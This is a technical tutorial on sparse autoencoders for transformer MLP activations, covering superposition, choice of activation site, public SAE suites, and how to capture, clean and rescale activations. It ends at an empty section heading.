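# Sparse autoencoders on transformer MLP activations: from collecting activations to intervening on features

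## What a sparse autoencoder does to an MLP layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes a vector of numbers from inside a larger network, such as a language model, and approximates it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs because a model's own units are often hard to interpret, with many active on texts that have nothing obvious in common. They hope that each learned direction tracks one thing a person can name, so that they can inspect it, switch it off and see what changes.

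### The MLP layer

Transformer language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers apply the same weights to each position separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it, so the final vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers. The model uses this final vector to compute a score for every possible next token.

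Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard MLP layer in one line, with h for the residual stream at one position:

MLP(h) = W_2 σ(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2

The up-projection matrix W_1 turns h into a longer vector. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each number in that vector separately. In the simplest case, ReLU, it sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The down-projection matrix W_2 then brings the result back to the length of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, the residual stream is 768 numbers long and the up-projection produces 3,072, four times as many. Some newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated version of this layer with a slightly different middle step.

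In GPT-2 small, the 3,072 values after an MLP layer's nonlinearity and before its down-projection are the *MLP activations*, and each coordinate of that vector is a *neuron*. The 768 values the layer adds to the residual stream are the *MLP output*. An SAE can decompose either vector, but the two have different properties.

It makes sense to look for meaning in single neurons because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special in the layer's computation. The residual stream has no such axes, since the model computes essentially the same thing if the stream is rotated and the neighbouring weights are adjusted to match. If any part of a transformer gave each concept its own coordinate, the MLP activations would be the natural place to look for it.

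### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

MLP neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning that a single neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model at the AI company Anthropic that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who sees this neuron fire learns very little about what the model is processing. In an older example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

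The best-known proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. With more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, so reading off one concept picks up interference from others. The interference is tolerable if most concepts are absent from most tokens.

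*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a very small case in which two concepts share a single number h. One adds 1 to h when present, and the other subtracts 1. ReLU(h) then recovers the first concept and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present and cancel out. If each concept is independently present on 1% of tokens, both are present on one token in 10,000, and each readout explains about 99% of its concept's variance. A linear readout explains at most 50%, however rare the concepts are. Storing the concepts this way therefore depends on their being rare and on the readout being nonlinear, and the autoencoder's design relies on the same two conditions.

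*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) orders four quantities, each far smaller than the next: the number of concepts active at one time, the number of neurons, the total number of concepts, and the number of possible combinations of active concepts. With 4,096 concepts and at most two active at once, there are already 8,390,657 combinations.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Suppose a two-neuron layer represents two concepts, one along each neuron's axis. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts. But the directions are still perpendicular, they do not outnumber the neurons, and rotating them back separates the concepts perfectly. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition is a property of directions, so its presence cannot be determined from what individual neurons respond to.

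Training can also produce polysemantic neurons without any crowding of directions. Bricken and colleagues found this when they trained models with extremely sparse activations, hoping to get monosemantic neurons. They explain it with an example of one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

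Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a real language model. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large models as a hypothesis. In October 2026, Cammarata challenged the premise itself, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in current language models have one main function.

If the concepts were merely rotated away from the neuron axes, a method that finds at most one direction per dimension could in principle recover them. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, is one such method. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this limit on the number of directions as a key reason the field moved on from such methods. In superposition, a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which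 is the reason to learn a larger set of directions.

### The decomposition

Let x be the vector of MLP activations at one token. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, x has 512 numbers. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Each d_i is a vector of length 1 in the 512-dimensional space. Each f_i is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of feature i on this token, and b is a vector that is the same for all tokens. A *feature* is one hidden unit of the autoencoder, with its activation f_i and its direction d_i. Many papers call it a "latent" because "feature" has several other uses. The set of directions is the *dictionary*. The dictionary is fixed after training, and only the activations change from token to token.

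The encoder computes all the activations in one pass:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The encoder first subtracts a bias b_d from the activation vector. It then multiplies the shifted vector by the matrix W_e, which has one row per feature, to measure how far the vector points along each row. Finally, it adds a separate bias for each feature and sets negative results to zero. A negative bias works as a threshold, keeping the feature at zero until the match with its row is strong enough. The decoder multiplies each f_i by its direction d_i, sums the results and adds b_d back. In this design, b_d is the same vector as b in the equation above. Bricken and colleagues did most of their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. Its two weight matrices together hold about 4.2 million numbers.

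Training adjusts these numbers to keep the reconstruction close to x and the sum of the feature activations small, so that most activations are zero on any given token.

The formula assumes that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction and its intensity to the distance along it. Barez and colleagues regard this "linear representation hypothesis" as a useful approximation. Linear readouts and edits along single directions work for many concepts, but in some documented cases no single direction captures how a network represents something. An SAE will still return a list of features in those cases, but the features need not correspond to anything the network uses as a unit.

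### Why sparsity makes it solvable

The dictionary and the equation for x alone don't determine the feature activations. The equation gives 512 conditions, one per neuron, on 4,096 unknown feature activations. If the directions span the space, this leaves 4,096 − 512 = 3,584 degrees of freedom, so infinitely many sets of feature activations reproduce the same vector exactly.

Requiring nearly all activations to be zero can make the problem solvable. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long sparse vector from a small number of measurements, gives conditions under which this is enough. If k of n features are active and the feature directions are suitably spread out, a number of neurons proportional to k log(n/k) suffices. For 16 active features out of 4,096, k log(n/k) is about 89. This leaves out the constant of proportionality, so it does not prove that 512 neurons are enough,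 but it shows that the idea is not absurd. The guarantee applies to methods that search for the sparsest fit. For a single linear map to recover every such combination, the number of neurons must grow nearly as the square of k.

An example with two neurons and three directions shows how penalizing summed activation favors sparsity. Let the dictionary be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1, and let the activation vector be (1.2, 1.6). The two axis directions reproduce it with activations 1.2 and 1.6, which sum to 2.8. The diagonal direction (0.6, 0.8) reproduces it alone, with activation 2. If the diagonal direction has activation c, the axis directions need activations 1.2 − 0.6c and 1.6 − 0.8c, so the total is 2.8 − 0.4c. This is lowest at c = 2, where both axis activations are zero. The penalty therefore selects the description with one active feature over the infinitely many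 with two or three. The directions are restricted to length 1 because, if the diagonal could grow to (6, 8), an activation of 0.2 would reproduce the same vector and the penalty would shrink without any gain in sparsity.

The sparsest description can also be wrong. In this example, the text could have contained the two concepts along the axes, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, and not the concept along the diagonal. The activation vector would be identical, so it couldn't reveal the mistake. The method assumes that one concept is a more likely explanation than two occurring together by coincidence, which is true only where concepts are rare and fairly independent.

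The encoder works in one pass, so it approximates the sparsest description and does not always find it. For example, an encoder row that responds to (0.6, 0.8) but not to (1, 0) or (0, 1) would need a dot product of zero or less with each axis. Its dot product with any positive mixture of the axes, including (0.6, 0.8), would then also be zero or less. A negative bias can solve this for inputs of one particular strength, but the row then gives the wrong output at other strengths.

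Bricken and colleagues accepted the approximation for two reasons. First, exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and they wanted to train on billions of vectors. An encoder that needs one matrix multiplication per vector can handle that many. Second, a very powerful search might find structure in the activations that the model's own later layers could never use. An SAE has nearly the same form as an MLP layer (a linear map, a ReLU, and another linear map), so it should be roughly as good at separating overlapping directions.

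### Where the method comes from

The idea behind SAEs is decades older than language models. Neuroscientists proposed that brains encode what they sense with few cells active at a time, and in 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images into sparse sums of learned patterns that resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. This approach became known as sparse coding, or sparse dictionary learning. Its classic algorithms run a new search for every input, whereas an SAE uses an encoder that is trained once and then reused.

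Lee Sharkey and colleagues applied the approach to superposition in a 2022 interim report from Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activation vectors from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained a simple autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on them. The autoencoder recovered the directions, almost completely even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than the true number of directions. They then applied the method to the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model. The results looked different enough from those on artificial data that the researchers called for more experiments to determine whether the autoencoder had found the model's real features.

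Two papers in the autumn of 2023 established the method for language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual stream of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their features scored higher than individual coordinates and principal components on an automated test of how well a short description predicts a feature's activity, although the advantage shrank in later layers. Bricken and colleagues then applied the method to the MLP activations of their 512-neuron model in October, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors.

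Applied to an MLP layer, the work runs in this order:

1. Choose the model, the layer and the vector to decompose.
2. Run a large body of text through the model and collect that vector at each token.
3. Choose the type of autoencoder, the number of features and the level of sparsity.
4. Train the autoencoder, and revive features that have stopped activating.
5. Put its output in place of the real activations and measure how much the model's predictions suffer.
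6. Work out what each feature responds to.
7. Change a feature's activation, run the rest of the model and measure the effect.

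## Choosing which activations to decompose

Researchers who study an MLP layer can train an SAE on the MLP activations, the MLP output, or the residual stream after the layer. They can also train a sparse network to predict the MLP output from the layer's input, which is called a *transcoder* rather than an autoencoder. The table gives the length of each vector in GPT-2 small and its older name in TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing a model's internal activations. N is the layer number, counted from 0.

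| Target | Length | Name in TransformerLens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | 3,072 | `blocks.N.mlp.hook_post` | Which combinations of neurons does the layer use? |
| MLP output | 768 | `blocks.N.hook_mlp_out` | What does the layer add to the residual stream? |
| Residual stream | 768 | `blocks.N.hook_resid_post` | What information is present here, whichever layer put it there? |
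| MLP output, predicted from the input | 768 in, 768 out | `blocks.N.ln2.hook_normalized` in, `blocks.N.hook_mlp_out` out | How does the layer turn its input into its output? |

### What each target can explain

Bricken and colleagues chose the MLP activations because they saw no way to eliminate them from the analysis. The hidden states of a one-layer, attention-only transformer can be removed from its equations, but the ReLU in an MLP layer prevents this. Features of MLP activations can also be related directly to neurons, since the entries of each feature direction d_i give how much each neuron participates in that feature.

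The site matters a great deal when the units of analysis are single coordinates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with the first noun. They fixed most coordinates at their average values and looked for the small sets that, left unfixed, preserved the model's preference for the right verb. These sets were about 100 times smaller for MLP activations than for MLP outputs, which they suggest is because only the activations have a privileged basis. An SAE learns its own directions, however, so it need not gain as much from using activations instead of outputs.

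An SAE on the MLP output has fewer parameters than one on the MLP activations. In GPT-2 small, with 32,768 features, its two weight matrices hold about 50 million numbers instead of 201 million. Its feature directions lie in the residual stream, so researchers can compare them directly with features from other layers. But many different activation vectors produce the same output, so researchers can't tell from these features which neurons produced them.

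Residual-stream features may be unrelated to the MLP layer just before them, because the stream also carries the outputs of all earlier layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) replaced activations in Google's Gemma 3 models with SAE reconstructions. The model's loss rose more for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP-output SAEs, although both left roughly the same share of variance unexplained. An error in the MLP output corrupts only one layer's addition to the stream, so a score at one site is little guide to the quality of an SAE at the other.

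A transcoder has the same two steps as an SAE, but a different target. With h for the MLP layer's input, after the normalization that rescales the residual stream, a simple version is

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ŷ = W_d f + b_d

Training a transcoder minimizes ‖MLP(h) − ŷ‖² while keeping f sparse. Researchers use transcoders to trace computation. Tracing an MLP-output feature back to the layer's input requires going through thousands of nonlinear neurons, whereas a transcoder's encoder connects its features to the input directly. If researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between features in different layers become linear.

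A *skip transcoder* adds a term W_skip h to ŷ, where W_skip is a learned linear map. This term models the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, leaving the sparse features to model the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that it improved reconstruction at a given sparsity.

Transcoders are less accurate than MLP-output SAEs. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), an earlier suite for Gemma 2, transcoders raised the model's loss more than these SAEs did with the same average number of active features per token (L0). This is expected because an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to compute it from the MLP's input. A transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the MLP's.

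### Finding out which site a paper means

Researchers often write "MLP SAE" without saying which MLP activations the SAE decomposes. In *Gemma Scope*, the term means an SAE trained on the MLP output. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, likewise use "mlp" to label features of the MLP output in Pythia-70M. An early post on the same model, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, instead describes "mid-MLP" activations with 2,048 values per token. Pythia-70M's MLP output has only 512 values, the same as its residual stream, so the mid-MLP activations must come from inside the MLP.

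Vector length narrows the options but does not always identify which activations an SAE decomposes. In GPT-2 small, the values just before and just after the MLP's nonlinearity both have length 3,072, and the MLP output and the residual stream both have length 768. The hook name resolves both cases because it identifies the exact point in the code where the software copies the vector. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, labels its *2-MLP_32K-OAI* page "MLP - 32k". The hook name is `blocks.2.hook_mlp_out`, so the SAE decomposes the MLP output of layer 2, the third layer. Neuronpedia's *9-MLP-OAI*, from an older set, has the label "MLP Post" and no recorded configuration. The label suggests MLP activations, and decoder directions of length 3,072 would rule out the MLP output.

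Hook names also depend on the TransformerLens version. According to *The Hook System*, the current default interface uses new names, and a compatibility mode restores the old ones. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the MLP output as `blocks.N.mlp.hook_out`, which is easy to confuse with `blocks.N.mlp.hook_post`, the older name for the MLP activations.

Feeding an SAE a vector of the wrong length stops the program with an error. If the vector has the right length but comes from the wrong place in the model, as when someone applies an MLP-output SAE to the residual stream, the program runs and returns a meaningless list of active features. The only sign of the mistake is a poor reconstruction.

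### What the down-projection discards

The down-projection matrix, W_2 in the MLP formula and W_down from here on, maps GPT-2 small's 3,072 MLP activations to 768 numbers. Its rank is at most 768, so its *null space*, the set of vectors it maps to zero, has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions. Adding a vector from the null space to the activations doesn't change the MLP output or anything the model computes afterwards.

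An SAE trained on the activations with squared error must reproduce these dimensions anyway. Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error, and split it into a part e_0 in the null space and a perpendicular part e_1. Then

‖e‖² = ‖e_0‖² + ‖e_1‖²

W_down e = W_down e_1

The loss counts both parts of the error, but only e_1 affects the rest of the model. For example, a layer with two neurons that outputs their sum has W_down = (1, 1). If its activations are (3, 1), the reconstruction (2, 2) gives the correct output, 4, while (4, 2) gives 6. Both reconstructions have a squared error of 2, so the loss penalizes them equally even though only the second changes the layer's output.

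The share of GPT-2 small's activation variance that lies in the null space of W_down has to be measured, because the activations don't vary equally in all directions. If they did, the share would be three quarters. A singular value decomposition of W_down gives the null space, and projecting a sample of activation vectors onto it gives the share. The decomposition also identifies directions that W_down shrinks almost to nothing, where the loss is nearly as misleading as it is in the null space.

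One remedy is to minimize ‖W_down(x − x̂)‖² instead, which counts only errors that affect the MLP's output. But this loss doesn't constrain the component of each decoder direction d_i in the null space of W_down, so d_i would no longer reliably show which neurons take part in the feature.

Since W_down is linear, a feature's contribution to the MLP output is f_i W_down d_i. All the directions d_i have length 1, but the vectors W_down d_i can differ greatly in length. In the two-neuron layer, a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5 adds 7 to the output, while one with direction (0.8, −0.6) and the same activation adds 1. Ranking features by activation can therefore give a very different order from ranking them by effect. A feature whose direction is in the null space of W_down can track a concept perfectly and have no effect on the MLP output.

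*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses the same projection for sparse combinations of neurons, multiplying each combination by the output weights to find what it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying by the input weights gives the direction in the stream that most strongly activates those neurons. This direction is approximate because the calculation leaves out the nonlinearity.

Gemma 3 normalizes the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream. It divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. The size of a feature's final contribution therefore depends on everything else the layer outputs for that token, not only on W_down d_i.

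One advantage of training an SAE without regard to downstream effects, as Bricken and colleagues point out, is that those effects can serve as an independent check. Suppose a feature is active on one kind of text and also raises the probability of tokens that belong in that kind of text. The SAE was not trained to produce this match, so it is evidence that the feature matters to the model.

### Gated neurons and mixtures of experts

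Most current models use a gated MLP, which has two up-projections. For one neuron, let g be the result of the first, called the gate, and u the result of the second. The neuron's activation is

a = σ(g) · u

Here σ is usually SiLU, a smooth function that is close to g for large positive g and close to zero for large negative g, so the sign of a large activation comes from u. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. With g = −3 and u = 2, it is only about −0.3. GPT-2 small has no gate, and its nonlinearity, GELU, never goes below about −0.17, so all its large activations are positive.

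Positive and negative activations of a gated neuron push the MLP output in opposite directions, and different inputs can trigger them. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each gated neuron as two features, one per sign, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). When the activation a is large, it is roughly g · u, where g and u are the input's dot products with w_g and w_u, the neuron's rows in the two up-projections. Inputs along w_g + w_u therefore drive the neuron strongly positive, and inputs along w_g − w_u drive it strongly negative. They report that these two directions are nearly perpendicular.

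An SAE's feature activations are never negative, but it can still represent negative neuron activations because its decoder directions can have negative entries. Reproducing both signs of one neuron takes two features with opposite directions. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer, so covering both signs of every neuron this way would take 28,672 features. A dictionary of 32,768 features is only slightly larger than that, although it is eight times the width of the model's residual stream.

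Gating also makes it easy to collect the wrong vector. In GPT-2, the MLP activations are the output of the activation function, but in a gated MLP that output is only σ(g), which has not yet been multiplied by u. Recording the input to the down-projection gives the right vector in both designs.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If a layer has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, and the router sends each token to 8 experts, then the layer has 98,304 neurons, but at most 6,144 are active for any one token. An SAE trained on the full vector would mostly reproduce the zeros from unselected experts, while an SAE for one expert would receive only the tokens sent to that expert. The combined output of the experts always has the same length as the residual stream vector.

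*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite for seven Qwen models, avoids the problem by decomposing the residual stream in both mixture-of-experts and ordinary models. Single neurons may also be more specific in mixture-of-experts models because there are so many of them. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons matching particular two-word phrases in 20.1% of cases. They believe ordinary models can't reach that rate.

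### Choosing the layer

GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers. To choose among them when explaining a particular behaviour, researchers can replace each layer's output with its average over many texts, one layer at a time, and measure how much the behaviour weakens. This takes little compute, since it needs only 12 runs over the same prompts. A large effect makes a layer a good candidate, but a small effect doesn't rule it out, since another layer may be able to perform the same function.

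Layers also differ in how well the method works. Cunningham and colleagues had mixed success with MLP layers in 2023. Except in early layers, a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons sometimes had fewer than half its features active often enough for automated interpretation, and many were never active. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices, instead of one shared matrix, kept more features in use.

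He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, after training SAEs at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Reconstructions in the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance. Those in layers 2 to 4 did markedly worse, and quality then improved gradually towards the final layer. The researchers suggest that features mix more strongly in layers 2 to 4, but did not test this. This study and the earlier one measured different things in different models, so neither supports a general rule about depth. Someone without a particular behaviour in mind can train small SAEs at several depths before committing to a large one. McDougall and colleagues took a similar approach in *Gemma Scope 2*, offering the widest range of settings at four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model.

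### Downloading or training

Public suites now cover many open models, but mostly at the MLP output and the residual stream.

| Suite | Models | MLP targets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | GPT-2 small | MLP activations, MLP output |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | MLP output, and transcoders for the 2B model |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | MLP output, transcoders with and without skip |
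| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP output, transcoders |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | MLP output |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen models | None, residual stream only |

OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024) is the useful exception for MLP activations, which are one of the five sites it covers in GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* also displays OpenAI's "MLP Post" set from December 2023, but visitors can't run new text through it.

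Gemma Scope 2 has the broadest coverage. It includes MLP-output SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, with about 16,000 or 262,000 features. These are in folders such as `mlp_out` and `transcoder`. For most uses, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* recommends the four-layer selection, with about 64,000 or 256,000 features and 30 to 60 active per token. Tracing a computation through the whole model requires the folders that cover every layer.

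Llama Scope, by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, has 256 dictionaries, with two widths at each of four targets in each of 32 layers. Part of a suite this large is easy to overlook. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports finding no public transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama Scope's documentation lists them. In June 2026, He et al. promised to release the weights of Qwen3-Instruct SAE within months.

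Downloading a pretrained SAE makes sense when a suite covers the right model, layer and target. Otherwise, a researcher who wants to decompose MLP activations from a current model will usually have to train an SAE or settle for the MLP output or a transcoder. Training can start from an existing SAE for a closely related model. McDougall and colleagues made their SAEs for instruction-tuned models by continuing to train the base-model SAEs on chat data.

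A downloaded SAE needs a quick test before use. OpenAI's example code divides the squared reconstruction error by the squared length of the original vector. Reconstructing every vector as zero would score 1, so a result near or above 1 suggests that the activations come from the wrong layer or site, or that a rescaling step is missing.

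## Collecting activations and building the training set

An SAE learns only from the activation vectors it receives, so the choice of text and token positions limits which features it can learn. After collecting the vectors from the frozen model, researchers discard those from unwanted positions, then rescale and shuffle the rest.

### Choosing the text

Autoencoders are usually trained on activations from general text similar to the model's own training data. Bricken and colleagues used the Pile, a large public text collection, to train both their one-layer transformer and its autoencoders. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE that OpenAI trained on activations collected by running the GPT-4o base model on documents from the model's pre-training data. OpenAI then applied the SAE to fine-tuned versions of the model as they processed chat conversations.

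This practice relies on features of a base model carrying over to the chat model made from it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this on the residual stream in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024). In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE preserved the chat model's predictions about as well as an SAE trained on the chat model itself, once they excluded a small number of unusually large activations. Transfer failed in Gemma v1 2B, where the weights of the base and chat versions differed more than usual.

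The practice also makes the riskier assumption that general text contains enough examples of the behaviour under study. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), by the same researchers, compares two SAEs trained on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat with identical settings, each with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens. One learned from the Pile and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each explained less of the variance on the other's text while using more features.

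| Training text | Test text | Active features per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |

The gap was much larger for refusal, the behaviour the researchers wanted to explain. They computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, then tried to rebuild that direction from SAE features. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to do better than a single feature of the chat SAE. The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for a dedicated feature to improve the SAE much. The closest feature in the Pile SAE seemed to track references to harm in general, and often fired on words like "bomb".

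An SAE trained on the *base* model with chat text also reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with Pile text, so the training text mattered more than the model version. The comparison used one small model and one SAE per combination of model version and text, so the size of the effect may not generalize. Still, anyone studying a particular kind of text should measure reconstruction on it before interpreting features, and add more of that text to the training set if reconstruction is poor.

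### Capturing the vectors

The text must pass through the model's own tokenizer, since the same token ID stands for different text in different tokenizers. A common method is to join documents end to end, with a separator token between them, and cut the result into chunks of equal length. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fixed-length chunks for its Qwen3 SAEs. Chunk length varies widely between projects. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) uses 128 tokens for GPT-2 small, while *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. With 128-token chunks, an SAE cannot learn a feature that depends on something 500 tokens earlier.

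In the older TransformerLens interface, this code captures the MLP activations of layer 6 in GPT-2 small:

```python
model.eval()
with torch.no_grad():
    _, cache = model.run_with_cache(
        tokens,
        names_filter="blocks.6.mlp.hook_post",
        stop_at_layer=7,
    )
x = cache["blocks.6.mlp.hook_post"]
```

If `tokens` holds 16 chunks of 256 tokens, `x` has the shape 16 × 256 × 3,072. With the `names_filter` setting, the software saves only the vectors in `x`, and `stop_at_layer=7` ends the run after layer 6 because later layers cannot affect the result. The first line turns off dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero. With dropout on, running the same text twice gives different vectors.

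Multiplying `x` by the down-projection matrix and adding the layer's output bias directly tests whether the hook is right, without a trained SAE. The result should match the MLP output from the same run, apart from rounding. A vector from just before the nonlinearity has the right length but fails this test, as does the activation-function output of a gated MLP.

Researchers often store activations in one of two common 16-bit formats, float16 or bfloat16. Float16 rounds most numbers by at most 0.05% but cannot represent anything above 65,504. Bfloat16 has nearly the range of 32-bit numbers and rounds by up to 0.4%, which is still far smaller than an SAE's reconstruction error. Overflow is a much more serious problem than rounding. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) lost two of 24 planned runs when activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 1B exceeded the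 float16 range and became NaN ("not a number"). Checking each captured batch for infinite and NaN values catches such overflows before training starts.

Averages need more precision than the vectors themselves. In bfloat16, a running sum that grows by 1 at each step gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds to 256. Borobia and colleagues therefore computed their means and standard deviations with 64-bit numbers. Low precision is less of a problem for the SAE's weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found bfloat16 weights as good as 32-bit ones in all its tests.

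### Removing outliers and padding

Activations are many times larger at a few positions than at others. Kissane and colleagues looked for these outliers in 100,000 tokens from the Pile. In the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one token in 2,048 was an outlier, and every outlier was the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the text. In Mistral-7B, 0.19% of tokens were outliers. Of these, 63% were beginning-of-sequence tokens, 26% were the first newline and the rest were paragraph symbols. In the chat version of Qwen, 71% of outliers were other tokens among the first ten positions, so dropping only the first token would have missed most of them.

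The training loss squares errors, so a few outliers can dominate it. Suppose that 0.2% of vectors are 50 times as long as the others. They raise the average length by only about 10%, but they make the average squared length six times as large. A typical symptom is a high average reconstruction error or L0 that falls sharply when you leave out a handful of positions. Kissane and colleagues saw both averages inflated when they applied an SAE trained on the base or chat version of a model to the other version. They fixed this in Mistral-7B by training the base SAE on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new SAE.

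These measurements come from the residual stream, so anyone collecting MLP activations should check those activations separately. Plotting the vector lengths in a sample and listing the tokens with the longest vectors is usually enough to choose a cutoff.

The beginning-of-sequence vector is also poor training data. No earlier token can influence it, so it is identical in every chunk. If researchers exclude it from training, they should also leave it unchanged when they put SAE reconstructions into the model. Later tokens can attend to that position, so an error there can spread through the whole text.

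Padding is a problem in pipelines that keep documents separate and fill the short ones up to a fixed length. If documents average 200 tokens and chunks have 256, 22% of positions are padding. These positions are easy to reconstruct, so they lower the average error below its value on real tokens, and the SAE may end up with features that fire only on padding. The attention mask marks the real tokens, so it can be used to drop the padding. Filtering by token ID is less safe because GPT-2 has no padding token, and many programs pad with its end-of-text token, which also separates documents.

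Dropping every special token can remove the activations a researcher wants to study. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, the chat SAE's two features most related to refusal fired on the control tokens that mark the end of a harmful request, just before the model's answer.

### Rescaling

Activations differ in size between layers and models, which makes training settings hard to reuse. One common solution is to multiply every vector by the same number c, chosen so that the average length becomes √n, where n is the number of coordinates:

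c = √n / (average of ‖x‖)

The MLP activations of GPT-2 small have 3,072 dimensions, so their target average length is √3,072, or about 55.4. If their average length is 11.1 before scaling, the scaling factor c is about 5. Outliers raise the average, so they should be removed before it is computed.

The scale of the activations affects the two parts of the training loss differently. Doubling all the activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the sum of feature activations, so a sparsity penalty with the same coefficient has half the relative weight. After rescaling, a coefficient that worked at one layer is a reasonable starting point at another. It's still necessary to check which scale a published setting assumes. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, divided by the average length, which makes the new average 1 instead of √n.

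Borobia and colleagues instead scaled each coordinate to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. For MLP activations, this is a bigger change than multiplying them all by one number. A neuron that barely varies would count as much in the loss as one that varies a lot, and researchers would have to convert the decoder directions back to the original scale before identifying which neurons take part in a feature.

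An SAE trained on rescaled vectors gives wrong results on raw ones. If c was 5, raw vectors are a fifth of the expected length, and many features never reach their thresholds. For the ReLU encoder described earlier, there is a simple way to avoid this, because

ReLU(W_e(cx − b_d) + b_e) = c · ReLU(W_e(x − b_d/c) + b_e/c)

Dividing both biases by c therefore produces an SAE that works on raw activations. Its directions stay the same, and its feature activations are c times smaller.

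### Sampling and shuffling

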